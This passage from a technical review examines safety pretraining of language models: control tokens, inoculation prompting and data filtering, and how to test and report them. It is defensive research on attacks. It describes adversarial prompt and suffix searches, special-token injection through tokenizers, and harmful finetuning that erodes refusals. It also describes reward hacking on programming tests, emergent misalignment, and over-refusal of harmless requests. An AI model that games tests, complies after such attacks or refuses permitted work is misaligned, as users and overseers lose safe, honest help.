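### What the token adds to refusal training

Ordinary refusal training, which used the same refusals as Token Inoculation but no hazardous answers, cut the largest Qwen model's WMDP-Bio score to 1.9%, compared with 17.9% for Token Inoculation. So the refusals account for the low hazardous score, and training on hazardous answers under the token raises it. But that training also makes the model refuse far fewer harmless questions. The inoculated model refused 33 of 166 virology questions, compared with 97 for the model with refusal training alone. Refusal training alone also lowered the benign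 average to 47.9%, compared with 74.2% for Token Inoculation.

Lee and colleagues think that a model trained on both outcomes learns to base its refusals on the answer it would otherwise give, whereas a model trained only to refuse reacts to the general subject. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the token-marked finetuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge, as measured with the token, also distinguished better between hazardous and harmless questions. The correlation was 0.54 over 24 runs, which moderately supports the explanation.

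The marks in continued pretraining also lower the token-absent score. When Lee and colleagues left them out and kept the finetuning unchanged, the score was 36.9% instead of 17.9%, and virology accuracy was about the same. The marks therefore account for 19 percentage points of the fall in that model. This is the most direct evidence here that marking documents improves the token-free model, but it comes from a short extra stage on models that had already learned the biology. Lee and colleagues suggest marking documents from the start of pretraining as a next step, which they have not tested.

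### Inoculation prompting

The idea comes from finetuning, where the mark was originally an instruction in plain English. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a short system prompt asking for the unwanted behaviour before each training example, then tested the model without the prompt. In their simplest experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English.

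The instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its default language. A team in the Anthropic Fellows Program independently proposed the same technique to keep models from learning to cheat on programming tests. If a test checks only that the smallest prime divisor of 10 is 2, for example, a program that always returns 2 will pass. When the training prompts ask for code that works only on the given test, the model can learn from such examples and still write programs that solve the actual problem when nobody asks it to cheat.

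Inoculation prompting doesn't remove the behaviour either. Tan and colleagues finetuned models on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training data. Inoculation greatly reduced this misalignment under ordinary prompts, but the system prompt "You write secure code" could still trigger it. Inoculation instructions that mentioned "malice" almost eliminated the misalignment, while those that only mentioned being "evil" worked somewhat less well.

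### A change of format can produce the same score

Suppose a developer trains a model on examples of harmful advice and puts the same sentence about astronomy before each one. When the developer tests the model without the sentence, it gives harmful advice less often. The sentence has nothing to do with harm, so it can't have given the model a reason for the harmful advice. The model has learned to give such advice when the prompt looks like the training prompts.

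*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) describes a behaviour as conditionalized on a pattern if it is substantially stronger with the pattern than with a varied set of prompts that lack it. Any fixed pattern can have this effect, which can weaken both wanted and unwanted behaviour when the pattern is absent. A low score without the token might therefore be due entirely to the change of format rather than to the token's meaning. Both researchers also co-wrote *Inoculation Prompting*, so the criticism comes partly from the original team.

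They repeated and extended seven experiments from the two 2025 projects, replacing the inoculation instruction with irrelevant sentences such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". In five of the seven, irrelevant prompts noticeably suppressed some trait at test time. The Spanish-and-capitals experiment showed no suppression, and one on programming was inconclusive. For models trained on insecure code, even using a different ordinary system prompt in testing than in training reduced emergent misalignment.

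Riché and Warncke also replaced the single instruction with many rewordings, sometimes thousands, so that the model could not rely on one fixed string. In an experiment with French as the wanted trait and playfulness as the unwanted one, the fixed instruction suppressed both. Rewording it brought back most of the French but only a little of the playfulness, as real inoculation should. With insecure code, however, the fixed instruction had reduced misalignment, and rewording it eliminated the whole reduction.

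They conclude that conditionalization explains part of the published benefit, but the amount varies by experiment and they can't determine it. They still think inoculation mostly does what its inventors claim when it works well. Each data point comes from a single training run, so the size of any one effect is uncertain.

Their experiments suggest some controls for any claim based on a score measured without the token. Testers can train a comparison model with a mark that has no relevant meaning. They can also vary the mark's wording and measure how much the score changes when one neutral prompt replaces another. They should also track a trait the developer wants to keep, because if it disappears along with the unwanted one, the format is a likely cause.

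This objection applies less to Token Inoculation than to a method that trains only under the mark. Its finetuning data included both refusals and ordinary answers without the token, so the test format was familiar, and accuracy on non-science subjects was the same with and without the token. Lee and colleagues present their run without pretraining marks as the control that Riché and Warncke recommend. That run shows that marking has an effect, but it doesn't show that this effect depends on marking the hazardous sentences. Testing that would require a model pretrained with the token before a random 40.5% of the biology sentences.

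### Teaching the model what the token means

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to give a new token a meaning during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and finetuning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of artificial documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The documents describe AI systems that behave badly in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, and behave well outside it. After some general chat training, O'Brien and colleagues finetuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that used the token to place the model in quarantine.

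Without the token, the model gave misaligned answers to 21% of new advice questions, compared with 49% for a model without the midtraining. On six broader tests, it averaged 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. These reductions are large, but 21% is still a high rate of misaligned advice.

The experiment includes good controls for conditionalization. A model finetuned with the same system prompts but without the midtraining was no less misaligned than one finetuned without the prompts, so the change of prompt alone doesn't explain the result. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote documents that gave the token a harmless meaning, such as a mode where the AI relates everything to baking. These documents reduced misalignment by about 9 points on the advice questions and 13 on the broader tests, compared with average reductions of about 32 and 20 points for documents about unsafe behaviour.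 A fair share of the benefit on the broader tests may therefore come from learning about a special mode, regardless of what the AI does in it.

The boundary around the mode also leaked. None of these prompts contains the token:

| System prompt | Misaligned, advice questions | Misaligned, broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
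| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The ordinary word "quarantine" was enough to undo the improvement on the advice questions. Before the finetuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0% and 2%, so the words alone did not cause the problem. A token-absent score from a single neutral prompt would not have shown this.

The recipe didn't transfer reliably either. At 30 billion parameters it didn't help consistently, and at 550 billion it helped on the broader tests but not much on the advice questions. Using more documents could also increase misalignment, which was 38% on the advice questions with 1.8 billion tokens of documents, against 26% for a new model trained on 300 million. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model starts to retain the bad behaviour but not its restriction to quarantine. Plain inoculation prompting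 did better on the advice questions and about as well on the broader tests. For now, giving the token a meaning before finetuning has no clear advantage over an English instruction, at least in supervised finetuning.

### Showing the model what to do without the mark

Why does inoculated behaviour leak? Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, point out that standard inoculation puts the same instruction in front of every example. The data never show how the model should behave without it, so the model has to guess where the boundary lies. In one of their six experiments, the instruction was "You give reckless financial advice". They tested for leakage with prompts that don't ask for such advice, including one that casts the model as a driving instructor who teaches students to avoid reckless manoeuvres. Leakage is the average strength of the unwanted trait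 over several kinds of prompt like this, on the scale

leakage = (x − b) / (a − b)

where x is the tested model's score, b is the score before finetuning, and a is the score after finetuning on the same bad examples with no instruction. A leakage of 0 means that finetuning did no harm, and 1 means that inoculation didn't help.

Their remedy, Stratified Inoculation Prompting, needs a few clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In an earlier post, Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe a training set with 5,000 entries. Of these, 3,750 show both traits and carry the inoculation instruction. The other 1,250 are 250 clean examples, each repeated about five times under varied prompts. Some of these prompts are neutral, some are unrelated facts, some ask for the opposite of the unwanted trait, and some explicitly tell the model to reject the inoculation instruction.

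Compared with standard inoculation, this method reduced leakage in all six experiments and kept more of the wanted trait on average. Repeating the 5% of clean examples until they made up 25% of the training examples worked about as well as using 25% or 50% different clean examples. The varied prompts also helped, since standard inoculation with the same repeated examples leaked more. The earlier post, based on five experiments, found the same leakage as in a model trained only on clean data, but the later paper finds somewhat more.

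Failing to mark bad text increases leakage much more than marking clean text by mistake. Leakage rose substantially when Dymkiewicz and colleagues let bad examples into the clean group, but hardly changed when they put the inoculation instruction on clean examples instead. If the same holds for control tokens in pretraining, developers should mark doubtful text, as Maini and colleagues did by keeping the higher of two harm scores. But marking clean text may have other drawbacks. When Lee and colleagues marked 86% of their biology sentences, accuracy on virology questions fell.

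False alarms also weaken the link between the mark and the behaviour. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced half of the bad responses under the instruction with clean ones, the unwanted trait under that instruction fell by roughly half. A low token-present score can therefore reflect noisy labels, so it doesn't prove that the model lacks the behaviour.

All of this evidence comes from finetuning on small datasets, with one wanted and one unwanted trait at a time. The same is true of *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which replaces the English instruction with a learned token. The developer first trains the token on about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without, while the rest of the model stays frozen. The developer then finetunes the model with the token as the whole inoculation label and deletes the token's entry from the model before release.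 Users can't type the deleted token, but the results for "quarantine mode" are a reason to test related words as well.

### Inoculating all of pretraining

A 2026 proposal would extend inoculation to every document in pretraining and to later reinforcement learning. Each training text would begin with a short preface, which might tell the model that it is a helpful assistant about to continue a document of unknown quality. A separator token that users can't type would divide the preface from the document. The preface is meant to let the model learn to imitate bad text without taking it as an example for its own conduct. The proposal includes no experiments, so there are no token-absent or token-present scores.

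The theory of conditional pretraining points to a difficulty. If every document has the same preface c, then the preface carries no information about the document x, and

p(x | c) = p(x)

A perfectly fitted model would then continue the preface with ordinary web text, including insults. A related danger, noted in the proposal, is that the model might memorize a constant preface and ignore its meaning. The suggested remedy is to use richer prefaces that describe each text. These would work more like the labels of Korbak and colleagues, and their accuracy would matter in the same way.

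The scheme also differs from Token Inoculation at inference, because the operator would still put a preface before each request, but with different instructions. The relevant score would therefore be the one measured with the preface present. A prompt with no preface would be in a format the model had never seen in training. Gao and colleagues found the same weakness in their model trained with web addresses on every document. To avoid this, developers would probably need to leave some of the training text without a preface.

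## What do the scores show when an adversary controls the prompt?

How much an adversary can achieve depends on which parts of the system they can change. With text access, the adversary writes a prompt, and the operator's software puts a fixed control token in front of it. With token access, the adversary can also supply a different token or none. With weight access, the adversary has downloaded the model and can use any token, replace the decoder or train the model further. The best-known adversarial scores for conditional pretraining, from the 2023 experiment with "good" and "bad" tokens, cover only text access.

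### Red-teaming behind a fixed token

In that experiment, Korbak and colleagues used another language model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, as the adversary to write prompts meant to draw out toxic text, personal information or badly formatted Python. The model under test answered each prompt 512 times, and the prompt's score was the average penalty for those answers. InstructGPT then used the high-scoring prompts as a guide for writing the next batch. Each search ran for ten rounds of 20 prompts. Ten separate searches produced a total of 2,000 new prompts and about a million answers for each model and task.

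The conditional model's input always began with "good", and the decoder's block on "bad" probably strengthened that label's effect. At the start of a new sentence, the model usually predicts a label, because 99% of its training sentences had one. Suppose it gives 94% to "bad", 5% to "good" and 1% to all ordinary words together. Once the decoder removes "bad", "good" has five sixths of the remaining probability, or 83%. If the decoder worked as the paper's appendix describes, the model therefore repeated the "good" label, and with it the request for good text, at most sentence boundaries. The unprompted toxicity samples did not have these repeated labels.

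The reminders come too late to affect a sentence the adversary has already started, and the toxicity prompts were unfinished sentences. In training, a sentence that opened with an insult would have had the label "bad", so the training data had almost no examples of such a sentence after "good". This is the coverage problem from return-conditioned learning.

The conditional model still did well. After ten rounds, its average score on toxicity and personal information was up to ten times lower than the standard model's. Only filtering was about as robust across the tasks. Labels worked better when they were present throughout pretraining than when they were added only in finetuning. On personal information, the adversary needed ten rounds to push the conditionally pretrained model to the score the finetuned model had after one.

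The scores of all the models trained with feedback rose each round and had not clearly levelled off after the tenth. The published figures depend on when the search stopped, and a longer search would probably have raised them. The averages also cover every prompt found so far, including weak ones from the early rounds.

The comparison also favours the conditional model because Korbak and colleagues tuned the search settings to get the highest scores from the standard model. An adversary tuned against the conditional model might have found more effective prompts.

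### Averages and worst cases

The worst prompts found in the search give a more mixed picture:

| Task and unit | Standard pretraining | Conditional pretraining, with "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (probability) | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information (items per character) | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style (violations per character) | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Under adversarial prompts, the conditional model's toxicity score is one-sixth of the standard model's, compared with one-thirteenth without a prompt. Its worst score, 0.16, is about 145 times its own unprompted score and 11 times the standard model's unprompted score. So even with the "good" token, an adversary could make the conditional model much more toxic than the standard model is without a prompt.

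In the other two rows, the scores are worse than the standard model's. A score of 0.058 means about one item of personal information every 17 characters, compared with one every 28 for the standard model. The detector counts anything that looks like an e-mail address, including invented ones, so the model may not have revealed anyone's details. But "good" still failed to suppress the kind of text it was supposed to.

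The Python row is weaker evidence because its score counts violations in both the prompt and the answer, so some of the 0.71 comes from the adversary's own bad formatting. Two models could give equally well-formatted answers and still get different scores because their adversaries wrote different prompts.

Worst-case scores are noisier than averages because each comes from the single most successful prompt in a partly random search. Each model also had its own search, so the two columns don't compare answers to the same text. An operator choosing between training methods can reasonably give more weight to the averages. The worst cases are more relevant to someone worried about a determined adversary, who will reuse the one prompt that works.

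Unlikelihood training, which needs no control token, did even better on toxicity, scoring only 0.008 on its worst prompt. However, that model was also very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, so damaged language ability may partly explain its low toxicity. On personal information, unlikelihood training was the least robust method.

### Can a user type the token?

Whether a user has text access or token access can depend on a tokenizer setting. Each control token has its own reserved number in the vocabulary. When a user's text contains the token's name, the tokenizer can convert the name into that number, so that the model receives the real token, or split it into ordinary fragments, as it would any other unusual string.

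In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares converting a typed marker into its reserved token to SQL injection, in which a website mistakes a visitor's text for a database command. Willison's example is Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model with a reserved token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. By default, the tokenizer converts the marker's name into that single token. With a splitting option that Hugging Face added to its software in August 2023, it converts the name into six ordinary tokens instead. Willison says many implementations don't keep typed text separate from reserved tokens.

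The same weights can therefore give users text access in one service and token access in another. In a safe setup, the operator's software inserts the control token by its ID and splits all user input into ordinary text tokens. Tests of a hosted model should include the full serving software, because testing the model alone can't detect a mistake at this step.

Even after splitting, the model may still react to the ordinary words in a token's name, just as the plain word "quarantine" brought back misaligned advice in the midtraining experiment. Prabhumoye and colleagues used labels that were already ordinary text, such as "toxicity: 0.5", so any user can type them and no tokenizer setting will keep them out.

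The tokenizer offers no protection once the weights are downloaded, because an adversary can insert the reserved number directly. An open-weight release therefore needs scores with the negative token, with no token and after further training, even if the hosted model scores well. For the toxicity model of Korbak and colleagues, the mixture identity implies a negative-token score of about 0.015 to 0.13. In Token Inoculation, the token raises the largest model's score on hazardous biology from about 18% to 80%.

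### Adversarial suffixes and SafeBeam

Sam and colleagues tested their models with the harmfulness tag against a stronger adversary, which used an algorithm to search for an adversarial suffix. This is text that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The search requires the weights, but anybody can send the resulting suffix to a hosted service because it is ordinary text. The test therefore resembles a case in which the weights are public and an operator also hosts the model with a protective decoder.

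The results again depended on the decoder. With SafeBeam, which drops continuations likely to lead to the tag, models that received the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were much more robust than those that received it from the start or not at all. With standard decoding, the starting time made no noticeable difference.

Sam and colleagues call the SafeBeam result surprising. Without a suffix, SafeBeam had worked best with the model that saw the tag from the start. But a tag signal that is accurate on ordinary requests may be inaccurate when a request ends in a string unlike anything in the training data.

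The search appears not to have taken SafeBeam into account. As described, the algorithm optimised each suffix on the target model so that the answer would begin with a fixed, agreeable opening, and no step involved the tag's probability or the dropping of candidates.

If the search did ignore SafeBeam, the standard decoding scores come from an attack designed for more or less the system under test, while the SafeBeam scores show how well an attack on the bare model transfers to a decoder it wasn't designed for. An adversary who designed the suffix with SafeBeam in mind could do better, so the SafeBeam scores are probably too optimistic as estimates of the worst case.

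The ranking of starting times could also change. Models with a later start may be harder to attack through SafeBeam, or their suffixes may just have carried over less well. Each model had its own suffixes, and such searches vary in how well they succeed, so some of the difference may come from the search.

SafeBeam does not protect against an adversary who has the weights, because that adversary would not run it. The standard-decoding result applies instead, and in that result changing the starting time brought no noticeable benefit.

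### Filtering and resistance to retraining

A control token can't protect a model against someone who can leave it out of the prompt. Data filtering tries to protect the model by keeping unwanted material out of pretraining, so that no token can elicit it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that Lee and colleagues also used, fell from 52.8% to 39.9%. They saw no loss of general ability.

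Much of the remaining 39.9% probably doesn't reflect knowledge of biology. Three other language models could answer nearly a third of the questions correctly from the answer options alone. On the other questions, the filtered model scored 34.7%, compared with 43.2% for the unfiltered one and 25% for guessing. When the test left the options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer, filtered models did about as well as chance.

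O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences withstood. Harmless finetuning didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly wore away circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activations on forbidden subjects.

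300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, since WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. It is unclear how much that would slow down a well-funded adversary.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter single tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier flagged medical tokens. In one version, the model could still read the flagged tokens but didn't learn to predict them. Another version replaced them with a placeholder token. The placeholder is reserved, like a control token, but the model never saw the text it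 replaced, so typing it shouldn't help an adversary recover that text.

The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered text could match the placeholder model's error on medical text with about one 7,000th of the training compute. Matching the document-filtered model took about one 30th. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance.

The filtered models were much easier to retrain than the figure of 7,000 might suggest. Rathi and Radford counted how many tokens of medical text each one needed to catch up with the unfiltered model, and did the same for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, the placeholder model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the version that could still read the flagged tokens needed 3 times as many, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many.

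That last figure is far below the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering, but the two studies measured different things. Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical text and compared filtering with RMU. O'Brien and colleagues measured quiz answers in a much narrower field and compared filtering with circuit breaking. The gap between the two ratios is still a reason not to quote either as a general property of filtering.

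Larger models also needed less retraining as a share of their pretraining compute. Rathi and Radford tested no models above 1.8 billion parameters, so estimating the retraining compute for a large commercial model means extrapolating far beyond their results.

In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the placeholder model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model after the same refusal training, with no notable rise in refusals of other requests. This is surprising because a model that was never trained on dangerous material might be expected to have trouble refusing questions about it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily distinguish subjects it was trained on from those it wasn't. Toxic text is harder to distinguish because most of its words also occur in harmless text.

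### Where filtering stops helping

Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous information that an adversary puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages about hazardous biology that contained the answers to the test questions, and the models answered well. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence withstood further training combined with a passage containing the answer. Their models had no instruction tuning, and nearly all the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests.

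The protection also seems limited to knowledge. Toxicity and obedience to harmful requests are propensities, tendencies to respond in a certain way, and a model needs few specialised facts to insult someone. To examine this, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two instruction-tuned models from the SafeLM project. A language model graded the answers for compliance and for how useful they would be, and higher scores mean more successful attacks:

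| Attack | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Optimised text added to every prompt | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Finetuning all the weights on harmful answers | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Finetuning a small set of added weights | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The safety-pretrained model scored better than the comparison model when nobody attacked it, but worse when the prompt contained worked examples. About 1,200 steps of harmful finetuning removed its advantage.

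O'Brien and colleagues describe the safety-pretrained model as filtered, but the name of the file they link to also refers to rephrased text, refusals and "metadata_5p", which suggests a harmfulness tag at the 5% rate. If so, the table gives adversarial scores for a model trained with tags but tested without one in the prompt, and presumably without SafeBeam, which the paper doesn't mention. The high score with worked examples fits the theory of conditional pretraining, since a prompt full of harmful answers can easily outweigh the absence of a harmfulness tag.

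The comparison between the columns may not be quite fair. The standard model's file name includes "gsm" and the safety-pretrained model's doesn't, so the standard model may already have been finetuned on school mathematics, which weakens refusals. That could explain its score of 0.16 without an attack. It can't explain why the safety-pretrained model did worse with worked examples, since the extra finetuning should have put the standard model at a disadvantage there too.

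## How should such a model be tested and its results reported?

A useful test varies the training and the prompt separately to tell their effects apart. In a crossed design, the tester runs both models under four prompts: no token, the positive token, the negative token, and a plain-language safety prefix such as "The following text is polite and harmless."

The prefix gives the standard model a fair chance, since ordinary models also respond to requests for harmless text. The standard model has no control tokens in its vocabulary, so two of the eight cells stay empty. These are invented attack success rates (ASRs) on 400 harmful prompts:

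| Training | No token | Positive token | Negative token | Plain-language prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | – | – | 30% |
| Conditional | 36% | 8% | 70% | 27% |

Both models need the same training documents, with only the labels differing. The tester should state whether the conditional model is allowed to write control tokens itself.

Write S for the standard model's ASR and C for the conditional model's, with a subscript for the prompt (0 for no token, + for the positive token, p for the prefix). Four gains follow:

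whole-system gain = S₀ − C₊ = 40 − 8 = 32 points

gain from the weights alone = S₀ − C₀ = 40 − 36 = 4 points

gain from the token = C₀ − C₊ = 36 − 8 = 28 points

gain an ordinary model gets from a prefix = S₀ − Sₚ = 40 − 30 = 10 points

A paper that reported only the 32-point reduction in ASR would be accurate about the whole system, but someone who runs the weights without the token gets a reduction of only 4 points. Conditioning lowers ASR by 28 points in the conditional model and by 10 in the standard one, a difference of 18 points. For an operator who could instead add a prefix to a standard model, switching to the conditional model and its token would lower ASR by 30 − 8 = 22 points.

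The 18-point difference depends on how good the prefix is. If a better wording brought the standard model down to 20%, it would shrink to 8 points. Testers should therefore put as much effort into the prefix as the developer put into the labels. They should also try an irrelevant prefix, because a change of format can shift a score by itself.

The last cell in the table shows that the prefix lowers the conditional model's ASR by 9 points, about as much as it lowers the standard model's. In this example, conditional pretraining taught the model to respond to one token but did not make it more responsive to requests for safe text in general. If the prefix had lowered the conditional model's ASR to 12%, the operator could have gotten most of the benefit without a reserved token.

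Gao and colleagues ran a crossed comparison of this kind with web addresses. A suitable address raised capability scores by 0.5 points for the model trained with addresses and by 0.1 points for the standard model.

### How many prompts the test needs

The standard error of an ASR measures how much it would typically vary if the tester drew a new set of similar prompts. For 8% on 400 prompts it is

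√(0.08 × 0.92 / 400) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 points, so the true rate probably lies between 5% and 11%. The error is larger for rates nearer 50%, and the errors of two scores combine when one is subtracted from the other. If each model had its own random set of 400 prompts, the 4-point gain from the weights would have a standard error of

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 400 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 400) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 points. A gain of 4 points would then be compatible with no gain at all, which is what the theory of a perfectly fitted model predicts. The 18-point difference has a standard error of about 4.3 points by the same method, so it would be hard to put down to chance.

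Testing both models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that on 10% of the prompts only the standard model gives a harmful answer, and on another 6% only the conditional model does. The difference is still 4 points, but its standard error falls to 2.0 points. With separate sets of prompts, reducing the standard error to one point would take about 4,700 prompts per model.

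Sampling several answers per prompt reduces the standard error less than sampling the same number of answers from separate prompts. Five answers to each of 400 prompts make 2,000 answers, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.6 points for the 8%. But a prompt that draws out one harmful answer will often draw out another, so the real standard error is larger. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends estimating uncertainty in benchmark scores with mixed models, which are statistical models that can separate variation between prompts from variation between answers to the same prompt.

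Testers who choose a prefix, threshold or decoder setting by its ASR need fresh prompts for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten members including the United States, Japan and the European Union, suggests in *Best Practice* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the test items be used for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. Reserving a quarter of 400 prompts leaves only 100 for the final score, which would double the standard error of the 8% result to 2.7 points, so a test that involves much tuning needs more prompts from the start.

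None of these errors accounts for variation between pretraining runs. Two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by 4 points, so a developer who claims a gain of that size from the weights should ideally repeat pretraining, at least at a small scale, even though it is expensive.

### Same decoder, same conditions

Under the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, graders and scoring rules should always be the same for all models, but prompts and sampling settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. In the crossed design, the tester varies the prompt on purpose, so all other generation settings should stay fixed, including the temperature, the length limit and the number of beams. Testers should therefore compare SafeBeam with plain beam search.

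Evaluators should measure capability and over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) under the same condition as safety. Suppose that the conditional model refuses 25% of harmless requests with the positive token and 6% without it. A report that combined the 8% ASR measured with the token and the 6% refusal rate measured without it would describe a result that neither condition produces.

SafeLM shows how closely the two measures can be linked. In tests for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for that paper's own small models. When the researchers gave SafeLM's base model their own chat training, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17.3%, but ASR rose. Maini and colleagues found no loss of helpfulness from safety pretraining, but they compared models with nearly the same chat training, so both results can be right. The chat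 training seems to have a large effect on over-refusal, and a low ASR from one version of a model can't be paired with good helpfulness from another.

### A scorer with different mistakes

A small example shows how much a score can mislead when the same classifier labels the training data and grades the output. Suppose that 10% of the training text is harmful and the classifier catches 80% of it, with no false alarms. The harmful text that it misses gets the label "good". A perfectly fitted model with the positive token then writes harmful text at a rate of

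0.02 / (0.90 + 0.02) ≈ 2.2%

The true rate of harmful text falls from 10% to 2.2%. The labelling classifier would show a fall from 8% to zero. A second classifier that also catches 80% of harmful text, but makes its mistakes independently of the first, would show a fall from 8% to about 1.7%, the same proportional fall as in the true rate.

The classifier that evaluates a model's outputs should not share the errors of the classifier that labeled its training data. Two different classifiers may both miss a politely worded threat if they were trained on the same comments. Korbak and colleagues used the same scorer for labeling and evaluation. This is mostly harmless for Python style, because the checker applies published rules that define a violation. For toxicity, the reported thirteenfold reduction could partly reflect toxic text that Detoxify misses.

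Maini and colleagues had a better test of attack success rate, because they did not use the HarmBench judge to produce their labels. Their test of harmless requests overlaps somewhat with the labelling, since GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and also supplied safety scores for training the labelling classifier. This probably matters little, because deciding whether an answer is a refusal is different from scoring safety, and easier.

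Once the outputs exist, scoring them a second way takes little extra work. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) counted an answer as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of ten phrases such as "I'm sorry". They then scored the same answers with WildGuard, a trained classifier. The two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of the answers, and the safer model's advantage fell from 9.3 points to 8.2 with WildGuard. Testers should also have people grade a sample, since two automatic scorers can agree and both be wrong.

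### How good are the labels?

A control token can be no more informative than the labels used to assign it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* audited SafeLM's classifier on the Dolma 3 mix, an open pretraining collection. Of the 975 documents marked severe, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed 2.7% and judged 61% benign. The audit did not cover FineWeb, the web corpus that SafeLM's own labels were for.

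That leaves about 36% with scores from 2 to 4, so the classifier often detected a real problem but overstated its severity. Claude also gave a lower score to 85% of the documents that the classifier had scored 3, and to 98% of those it had scored 4. These figures rest on one language model's judgement, and no human checked the rescoring.

How much harm do such errors do? Take an invented corpus in which 10% of the text carries a "bad" label, 39% of that text is really harmful, and 2% of the text labelled "good" is harmful too. A perfectly fitted model would write harmful text at these rates:

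| Labels | Positive token | No token | Negative token |
|---|---|---|---|
| With false alarms | 2.0% | 5.7% | 39% |
| After correcting every false alarm | 1.9% | 5.7% | 100% |

Correcting the false alarms mainly strengthens the negative token's effect and hardly changes the score with the positive token. The harmful text that the classifier missed limits how low the score with the positive token can go. The audit didn't measure this text because it included only documents that the classifier had scored 3 or higher.

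An audit of a conditionally pretrained model should sample text with each label, including text that the classifier passed. The sample must be large, because if 2% of the "good" text is harmful, 1,000 "good" documents will contain only about 20 harmful examples. False alarms, where the classifier flags harmless text, also matter. They narrow the range of text the model generates when given the positive token, and may teach a chat model to refuse harmless requests about chemistry or computer security.

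### Testing again after benign finetuning

Two models can pass the same safety test but react very differently to further training. Lu and colleagues made six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and continued pretraining each on 500 million tokens from a different source. One source was ordinary web text, and another contained harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. After the same instruction tuning, all six copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and capability.

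The next stage was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Lu and colleagues measured refusal erosion:

erosion = refusal rate before the stage − refusal rate after it

Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the copy with web text lost 32.2 points and the copy with safety text lost 24.0. The same pattern appeared when the models were instead trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. The effect nearly vanished when the 500 million tokens were a very small share of all pretraining, so it may be weak in large commercial models. The models had no control tokens, but the same lesson applies to testing models that do, because no score taken before the extra training would have revealed the difference.

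After finetuning a conditionally pretrained model, the tester should repeat the whole crossed design. Suppose that finetuning on mathematics moves the conditional model in the example from 36% to 39% without a token, and from 8% to 24% with the positive token. A tester who only tested without the token would think the model was stable, but the reduction from using the token has shrunk from 28 points to 15. This could well happen if the finetuning data contains no control tokens and the model gradually stops responding to them.

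The report should also describe the finetuning data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, finetuning on 60,000 chemistry examples raised the attack success rate on direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. A developer who tests with such a mixture will get a much better score than a customer who finetunes on chemistry alone.

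### Which score should come first?

In the invented example, the headline figure could be 8%, the score of the system as deployed, or 70%, the worst score that someone with the weights can produce by changing the token. Either choice has support in official guidance.

The deployed score is useful because it estimates what users will encounter. In its guidance, the International Network recommends test conditions that match actual use as closely as practical. In its ARIA programme, NIST (2025) evaluates applications through a programming interface, so it tests the finished product with its safeguards. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) also focuses on real-world impact and lets organisations adapt the tests to their own goals.

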